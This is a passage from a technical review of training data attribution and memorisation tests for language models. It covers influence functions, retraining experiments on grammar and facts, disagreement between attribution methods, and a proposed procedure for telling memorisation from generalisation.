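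Their evidence for this comes from simulated random matrices, and the correction can matter even when most directions are flat. With a damping of 0.1, the formula multiplies movement in a flat direction by 10, but movement in a direction with a curvature of 10 by only about 0.1. If the gradients lie mostly in the few curved directions, the correction still matters a great deal.

The second suggested reason is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The influence methods' accuracy fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, while RepSim's stayed high. This makes it hard to choose a checkpoint, although the proximal response that Bae and colleagues proposed in 2022 does not require a converged model.

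The third reason, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 from the original and hardly changed its rate of harmful replies. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved them the same distance but raised the rate by 91 percentage points.

However, an influence score also depends on how much each parameter affects the measurement, so two parameter shifts of equal length can have very different scores. Comparing distances is therefore not good evidence against the formula.

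#### How far the result reaches

In most of these experiments, an example counted as correct if it was of the same kind as the test item, whether or not removing it changed the model's reply. This favours methods that look for similar texts. A harmless example with numbered steps might have made the reply about insider trading more likely by teaching the model to answer in steps, but it would count as incorrect.

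In its closest approach to a retraining test, the study fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results than the influence methods' for emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic. This is stronger evidence against the influence scores, but it does not show how a model would behave if it were trained without the selected examples.

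Li and colleagues also studied only adapters trained on small datasets and did not test EK-FAC. Other work on fine-tuning, such as removing influential bad advice, has found that influence scores do predict changes in behaviour. Li and colleagues' results are a good reason to test a method before relying on it, but they provide little evidence about how well EK-FAC works on pretraining data.

### Removing the indirect evidence for grammar

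Dai and colleagues ran the retraining test on pretraining data and got much better results for influence functions. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five small models that were trained on the same Wikipedia data and differed only in their starting parameters.

For each phenomenon, the researchers used several hundred pairs of correct and incorrect sentences to calculate the influence scores and kept the rest for testing. They then excluded the direct evidence, meaning the training sentences that hand-written rules identified as containing the construction. They removed the 60,000 most influential sentences from the others, about 2.5% of the corpus. Each new model started with the same parameters as the original model and saw the remaining sentences in the same order.

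The table shows the average percentage of test pairs on which the models preferred the correct sentence, for four of the phenomena. The incorrect form is in brackets.

| Example | All data | Random sentences removed | BM25 sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman (women) cleans every public park | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (suffers) | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
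| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones did, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest usually had little effect, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

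The influential sentences also helped mainly with their own phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's influential sentences lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by a median of only 0.3 points.

#### Indirect and direct evidence

The models therefore relied partly on sentences that did not contain the construction according to the rules. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for test sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". Both require the model to match "themselves" to a plural subject, but only the test sentence has a clause between the subject and the verb.

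Across the 15 phenomena, direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% and a maximum of 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. These shares depend heavily on how many sentences are counted. For test sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", direct evidence made up 90% of the top 100 sentences but only 15% of the top 60,000. It was the majority of the top 100 for four phenomena. Someone who read only the top 100 sentences for one of these four might conclude that the model had learned the construction mainly from direct examples, and would miss the many weaker influences further down the list.

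For five phenomena, the corpus had enough direct evidence for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 direct sentences as well. This lowered accuracy less than removing the influential indirect ones. For the sentences about boys and Natalie, accuracy was 69.1% without the direct sentences and 64.2% without the indirect ones. This does not show that indirect evidence matters more, because they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones by influence, and they left between 13% and 87% of the direct evidence in the corpus.

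#### What the fall in accuracy means

Some of the "indirect" sentences contain the construction. For agreement between words such as "this" and the noun that follows, the rules excluded a sentence only if its noun was on the test's word list. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counted as indirect evidence because "products" was not on the list. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened.

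The largest falls in accuracy are also hard to interpret. A model that knew nothing about the sentence with "herself" would choose the correct version about half the time, but models retrained without the influential sentences chose it only 6.3% of the time, so they consistently preferred the wrong version. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for poorly learned phenomena, removing the influential sentences may only have shifted the models' preferences for the sentence patterns used in the test.

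Accuracy generally fell most on the phenomena the models had learned least well. Sentences with "only" were an exception, because the models started at 82% accuracy on them. A high test score can therefore depend on a small part of the training data, which can't be seen from the score alone.

The experiment tested the 60,000 sentences as a group, so it does not show that any single score is accurate. For two phenomena, Dai and colleagues also tried removing just the top 20,000. The extra fall was about 60% as large as with all 60,000, though they had removed only a third as many sentences. This suggests that sentences nearer the top mattered more, but it does not test the whole ranking.

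### Looking for a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues instead chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model with the sentences that contained it and another with those sentences removed. They kept only the test items that the first model passed and the second failed. The removed sentences were presumably the source of the first model's success on these items, so a good attribution method should rank them highly for that model.

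The researchers applied three attribution methods to GPT-2-type models: K-FAC, TrackStar and a comparison of gradients without curvature correction. They measured precision in the top ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the property. The table gives the best result of the three methods for the models trained on the most text.

| Property | Example | Best precision in the top ten |
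|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few (all) cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself (herself) | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection | Paris is in France (Germany) | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Paris is in France (Germany) | 26% |

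BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision because words such as "himself" identify the construction. It matched the best attribution method for questions and did worse on the other properties. It did poorly on facts partly because the researchers ranked the sentences by subtracting the score for the wrong sentence from the score for the right one. With BM25, "Paris" cancels out because it is in both, and any sentence that mentions France ranks highly. BM25 did substantially better when they used only the right sentence, which is closer to how Chang and colleagues used it.

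Precision measures how well a method finds direct evidence, which is only part of what makes an answer more likely. When precision is 30% for reflexives, the other 70% of the sentences are not necessarily errors. Dai and colleagues showed by retraining that sentences without a construction can still help a model learn it, and many of the other sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found were related to the construction.

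#### Why facts were harder

The researchers had trouble isolating the source of a fact. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find that named both of the things a fact connects, such as Paris and France, and many sentences that named only one, but the share of facts that the Wikipedia model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The search may have missed some wordings of the facts, and the model may have guessed other facts correctly.

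Removing sentences could even correct an answer. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, the model no longer confused it with Prague when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. Only 261 of the 3,221 facts met the condition that the full model knew them and the other model did not.

Only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts named both of the things the fact connects, partly because text about either one alone is much more common. About 22% of the sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to normalisation, which favours very short texts. Other top sentences stated the same relation for a different place, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" with neither name.

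#### A correction on surface features

In reviewing earlier work, Sindlinger and colleagues write that Grosse and colleagues found influence to depend on surface features rather than meaning. This was broadly true only of the smallest model in that Anthropic study. Sindlinger and colleagues are more accurate in their discussion of limitations, where they cite the finding as evidence that influence functions find more abstract structures at larger scale. Their own models were smaller than any in the Anthropic study, so weak results on them should not count against this trend.

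### Differences between training runs

Every retraining test compares models that might have differed even if they had been trained on the same data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that traditional attribution methods do not properly account for this.

The differences in Dai and colleagues' study were large for some phenomena. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", the five original models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Removing random sentences raised the average accuracy for the sentences about boys and Natalie by about 3 points. Starting each new model from the same parameters as its original makes comparisons more reliable but does not remove all the randomness.

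The problem is much worse for a single document. Suppose that removing it lowers accuracy by one point, and that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. To estimate the effect with a standard error of half a point, researchers would need about 600 independent runs with the document and 600 without it. Removing thousands of documents at once has a larger effect, so measuring it takes fewer runs.

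Randomness also lowers the LDS. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the target as the expected result over all possible training runs, but researchers can only average a few. If V is the variance of the true differences between subsets, σ² the variance between runs on the same subset, and R the number of runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of about

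√(V / (V + σ²/R))

Suppose V is 1 and σ² is 4. A method that predicted every expected result perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.45 if each subset were trained once, and 0.89 if each were trained 16 times. This is probably why Bae and colleagues saw the LDS of several methods improve as they trained more models per subset. A score from a study with few runs may therefore understate how good a method is, and scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* derives a correction for the Pearson version and converts the corrected value to a rank correlation by assuming that the predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution.

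Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose every model trained with a certain document gives a dangerous reply with probability 0.5. Without the document, half of the models do so with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the document matters to anyone deploying one of these models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how the whole distribution of results depends on the data, and they identify training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

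They also derive influence functions within this framework, as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the loss curves upwards everywhere. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis for neural networks. But a safety tester usually has one finished model, and a result about the distribution of training runs may not explain why that model behaved as it did.

### Documents whose effects do not add up

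An influence function predicts the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up their individual scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that this follows from the formula whenever the measurement is a test prediction or test loss. The formula extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in how much a document counts in training, so it cannot capture how one document's effect depends on whether another is present.

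Duplicates show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that two identical documents are a model's only source for the year in which a library opened. Let w represent how strongly the model connects the question with the right year, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a complete one. Each copy adds a loss of ½(w − 1)², which pulls w towards 1. Weight decay adds 0.05w², which pulls it back towards 0. With n copies, the total loss is lowest at

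w = n / (n + 0.1)

| Copies in the training data | w | Change from two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.952 | – |
| 1 | 0.909 | −0.043 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.952 |

Removing either copy lowers w by only 0.043, because the remaining copy still teaches the model nearly the whole connection. A researcher who tested the documents one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, and would expect removing both to lower w by about 0.087. Removing both actually lowers it by 0.952, 11 times as much.

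The influence function does even worse. At w = 0.952, the gradient of each copy's loss is −0.048 and the curvature is 2.1, so the formula predicts that w will fall by 0.023 if one copy is removed and by 0.045 if both are. Removing both actually lowers w by 21 times the predicted amount.

The error goes the other way when someone is choosing documents to add. With neither copy in the training data, adding one raises w by 0.909, so the two individual effects sum to 1.818, but adding both raises w by only 0.952. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this double counting and notes that selecting the examples with the highest individual scores tends to produce a redundant set. The paper adds a term for the interaction between examples and reports that, across six combinations of dataset and model, its predictions match the effects of removing groups much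 better than those of earlier influence methods.

The problem also arises without duplicates. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that even in linear regression, removing a group of data points can have an effect any number of times larger than the sum of their individual effects. In another of its examples, the two points with the largest individual effects have less effect together than one of them has alone. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) also finds that data points with little individual influence can be highly influential when removed together. Removing the 100 highest-scoring documents may therefore change an answer less than removing a different 100 would.

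The LDS has a related weakness because its predictions are sums of individual scores. In the library example, a random half of a large corpus contains neither copy about a quarter of the time. Models retrained on those halves would fail the question, but the sum of two scores near zero could not predict that failure.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tested a predictor that allows for interactions between groups of training data. Its direct predictions had a correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining. The correlation was only 0.386 when the researchers reduced the predictor to one score per group and added the scores up, as the LDS requires. A low LDS can therefore result from interactions between documents rather than from errors in the method's scores.

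A retraining test for memorised text therefore has to remove all the copies. If a passage occurs thousands of times in a corpus, removing the 100 most influential copies will probably leave the model able to recite it, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that those copies were irrelevant. Searching the corpus for the passage and slightly different versions of it is a better way to choose what to remove than using the influence ranking alone.

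### Disagreement between attribution methods

Attribution methods can also rank the same documents differently for the same query. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods, using each to rank the same 1,000 random training documents for each of 35 combinations of base model and fine-tuning dataset.

Even gradient-based methods could produce rankings that disagreed with each other. The average rank correlation between methods that simply compare gradients and one that corrects for curvature was negligible. That correction was a fast approximation following DataInf, so the result does not show how well EK-FAC would agree with a gradient comparison.

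Schoenegger and Roth then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. When both methods came from the same family, these predictions were usually more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings correlate weakly.

A less reassuring explanation is that the two methods may agree on some queries and rank the documents in opposite orders on the rest. The test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so a method that ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of either +0.5 or −0.5. The average correlation can therefore be close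 to zero even if every prediction test succeeds. This would be a serious disagreement for attribution, because on those queries one method would rank as most helpful the documents that the other ranks as most harmful.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents to see what the methods had matched. BM25 often picked up instructions and templates that recur throughout fine-tuning data. Gradients and activations grouped documents more by the kind of reply. For example, they sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests close to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. These texts have different subjects, but in both the assistant gives a standard reply instead of solving a task. A researcher tracing a refusal could therefore get quite different top-ranked documents depending on the method.

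The study did not retrain any models without the documents, so it can't show which rankings were more accurate. Experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the behaviour, since K-FAC was best for all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar was best for facts. Before tracing an answer of unknown origin, a researcher can run the candidate methods on a similar answer whose source is known and see which ones find it.

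## Attribution compared with other tests for memorisation

Most other tests for memorisation take far less computation than attribution, and some are better at finding copied text. Attribution is worth the extra computation mainly for questions that these tests cannot answer.

### Searching for the text itself

The simplest test is to search the training data for the model's answer. *Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine that does this quickly even for a huge corpus. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. A binary search can then find the phrase among 4.6 trillion positions in about 42 steps.

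*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to compare OLMo models' answers with all their training data, including the fine-tuning data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer and needs no GPU. When an OLMo model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the system found one step of the calculation in the fine-tuning data. The model may have copied this step or calculated it independently. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the retrieved documents caused the answer.

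Short matches are also common by chance. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, collected 2,000 everyday English sentences as prompts and found that 826 of them already occurred in OLMo 3's training data. Prompts that did not occur there in full still shared a stretch of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training data on average, and at most 49. The researchers therefore focused on matches of at least 50 tokens.

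PropMe measures how much training text a model reproduces with different kinds of prompt. It checks every reply against the full corpus using SimpleTrace, which follows the OLMoTrace procedure. The table gives the range across four combinations of model and corpus.

| Prompt | Replies with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
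| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 has the highest figure, and its long matches without a prompt were mostly coding exercises and code. The amount of training text a model reproduces may therefore vary greatly between situations.

Most test answers are much shorter than 50 tokens, so searching for the answer alone reveals little. Searching for the question and answer together is more informative. This requires an index of the whole corpus, which for OLMo 3 took 60,000–70,000 CPU hours to build and takes up 52 terabytes, but the same index can be reused for all later searches.

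Exact search also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 points below another method's. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

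*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found little overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. This is weak evidence that the model did not memorise its decisions, because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning and a match of a few words would mean little.

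### Comparison with text the model has not seen

One way to allow for chance matches is to check how often the model reproduces similar text from outside its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

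The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and for 1.84% of the newer passages, which are false positives. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be due to predictable text. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Cooper and colleagues also compare the probabilities that a model gives to passages. If c out of N unseen passages have a probability at least as high as the passage under test, its p-value is

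p = (c + 1) / (N + 1)

If one of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, p is 2/100 = 0.02. The calculation is valid only if the unseen passages are comparable to the tested one.

For whole books, the researchers compared each one with a later book by the same author. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so a model can memorise text that almost never appears in its output. For the same reason, a passage that fails the comparison may still be memorised. Passing the comparison shows that the model has memorised a passage, but not whether it used that passage to answer a particular test question.

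### Frequency in the training data

Another approach is to check whether a model does best on questions whose answers are common in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, pair phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer. For each pair they calculate

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

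Suppose "capital of Belgium" occurs once in each of 1,000 documents, and 800 of these also contain "Brussels", so the estimate for this pair of phrases is 0.8. If "larva of a housefly" occurs in 200 documents and 40 of them contain "maggot", the estimate is 0.2. Distributional memorisation is the Spearman rank correlation, across all the pairs in a test, between these estimates and the probabilities the model gives to the answer phrases. It describes a whole test and cannot classify a single answer as memorised.

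Wang and colleagues measured this correlation for Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation was significant and rose with model size, to above 0.35. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this figure is for phrases of three or five words.) On MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, the correlation was generally stronger for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions, and it fell as models grew. They found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

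The researchers conclude that models rely more on memorisation for facts and more on generalisation for reasoning. However, they define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model that assigned probabilities at random would appear to generalise. This matters for the maths result, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of GSM8K problems.

A positive correlation is also hard to interpret. A model may do better on common subjects either because it has stored the answers or because it has learned more about those subjects in general. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that simple word-overlap statistics predict performance on many standard tests, so a link with frequency is not unusual.

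Wang and colleagues looked for a causal link by adding up gradient dot products from several points in training for 50 documents per test item. Documents containing both phrases had more influence than those containing only the answer phrase. This supports their choice of phrases, but the sample was tiny and the method did not correct for curvature.

### Rewording the test

If a model has memorised the wording of a test, it should do worse when the wording changes. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) reports a lexical invariance test that replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from the WordNet database, which should leave the correct choice unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo 7B, one of the four models tested.

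| Task | Original wording | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) | 70.8% | 54.0% |
| Choose a practical way to reach a goal (PIQA) | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Choose the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Decide what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Match a verb to its subject | 89.7% | 76.0% |
| Match a word such as "herself" to its subject | 75.8% | 65.2% |

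Across the four models, accuracy on the first three tasks fell by 16–28% of its original value. It fell by 7–10% on WinoGrande and 7–16% on the grammar tasks.

These results show that the models depend on familiar wording, but not that they had memorised the test items. The synonyms were usually rarer than the original words, which could make a sentence harder even for a model that had learned the task well. Some also changed the meaning, although a language model classified about 95% of a sample of the reworded sentences as equivalent to the originals. Ruzzetti and colleagues also measured memorisation more directly, for example by checking whether a model could produce the second half of a test item from the first. These measures did not predict which items the models got right.

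Changing the facts that determine the answer, such as the fraction in Natalia's problem, is a more specific test because a model that still gives the old answer is probably repeating the original solution.

Making the same changes to new items can show how much of a drop in accuracy is due to the changes themselves. Suppose the changes lower accuracy from 80% to 60% on an old test, but only from 70% to 65% on new items of the same kind. The 15-point difference between the two drops is better evidence of memorisation than the full 20-point drop on the old test.

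### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation is the closest of these tests to attribution, because it measures what training on a particular example changes. Feldman's original definition concerned the labels of training examples, such as "cat" for a photograph. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended it to text:

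mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is a model trained on it, and M is the model's performance on example x. The first term is the average performance of models trained with x, and the second is the average performance of models trained without it.

Suppose x is a test question with its answer. Models trained with x answer the question correctly with an average probability of 0.9, and models trained without it with a probability of 0.3. The score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so x is strongly memorised. But if training on x never makes a model fail the question, a third (0.3/0.9) of the correct answers from models trained with x would have happened without it.

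Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore trained 2,000 to 4,000 image classifiers per dataset, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training data of only some of the models, so they could use the same models to score every example.

They also tried retraining only the last layer of a network as a shortcut, but this failed completely to detect memorised examples. This is another reason to be cautious about attribution methods that use only the last layer.

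Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models on each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million parameters and saw a random quarter of roughly 2 million documents. M was the share of tokens a model predicted correctly. Most of the highest-scoring texts were unusual, such as tables, passages in capital letters and documents in several languages. Reports of specific news events often had fairly high scores, while pages written from a template had low ones.

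A model may be able to recite a text even if the text's score is low. Among news articles with near-duplicates, the score correlated at −0.39 with the number of copies. If a passage has ten other copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, about 94% of the models that miss a given copy will still train on another. The test would therefore give a famous quotation a score near zero, although a text search would find it immediately.

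#### From a training example to an answer

Counterfactual memorisation starts from a training example and measures its effect on itself (its self-influence), whereas attribution starts from an answer.

Memorisation and attribution are closely related. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of x on another text x′ by replacing M(A(S), x) with M(A(S), x′) in both terms of their definition of memorisation. This let them use the same 400 models to look for the training documents that most affected a new text. The strongest links were between almost identical documents. Training on one news report raised accuracy on a copy of it by 38 percentage points, while training on a report of a hockey match raised accuracy on a differently worded report of the same match by 7 points.

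These are averages over many small models, so they may not describe the particular model under test. Influence functions apply to that model, but they can give a well-memorised passage a self-influence close to zero even when its counterfactual memorisation is 0.6.

Unlike the tests that need less computation, attribution can find documents that helped a trained model but share little wording with its answer. A text search would miss a worked example with different numbers, and rewording the question would not show where the model learned the method.

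### A procedure that combines the tests

There is no established standard for combining these tests. The following procedure is a synthesis of the studies above.

1. Search the whole training corpus, including the fine-tuning data, for the question together with its answer. Also search for translations and versions with different names or numbers. Run the same searches for new items to see how many matches occur by chance.
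2. Change the wording of the test items and, separately, the facts that determine their answers. Make the same changes to new items as a baseline. For a disposition such as objecting to shutdown, use new situations instead.
3. Run attribution on the original and changed items. Include a passage that the model is known to have memorised as a positive control, as Grosse and colleagues did with famous quotations. A passage with only a few copies in the corpus is a harder and more useful control.
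4. If the budget allows, remove all the copies from the training data and retrain. In a separate run, remove the documents that seem to teach the method. Compare both with the removal of similar random documents.

The table gives four patterns of results and the conclusion that each permits.

| Text search | Changed items | Attribution | Retraining | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the question with its answer | Accuracy falls much more than on new items | Copies rank near the top | Removing the copies lowers accuracy mainly on the original items | The model passed largely by memorisation |
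| Finds no copies in the whole corpus | Accuracy holds up | Documents that teach the method rank highly for many similar items | Removing these documents lowers accuracy on original and changed items | The model passed largely by generalisation |
| Finds the question with its answer | Accuracy holds up | Both copies and documents that teach the method rank highly | Removing the copies makes little difference | The test leaked, but the model did not need the copies to pass |
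| Covers only part of the corpus and finds no copies | Accuracy falls slightly | The method misses the known passage | Not done, or the results vary too much between seeds | Undetermined |

Without retraining, the first three conclusions are provisional. Other combinations also count as undetermined unless a further test explains the conflict. For example, if the search finds no copies but the model keeps giving the old answer to changed questions, the search may have missed a paraphrase.

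If a model's developer has not released the training data, outsiders can usually carry out only the second step. They can show that the model depends on the original wording or facts, but they can't identify the source.

A report of such a study should state:

- the measurement, including any wrong answer used as a contrast
- the exact model and training stage, and whether the same model produced both the answer and the influence scores
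- the share of the corpus searched, with separate figures for text search and attribution
- every filter, including any word search before scoring and any rule for discarding documents afterwards
- the baselines, such as BM25, random documents and new test items, along with the result of the positive control
- the number of random seeds and how much the results varied between them
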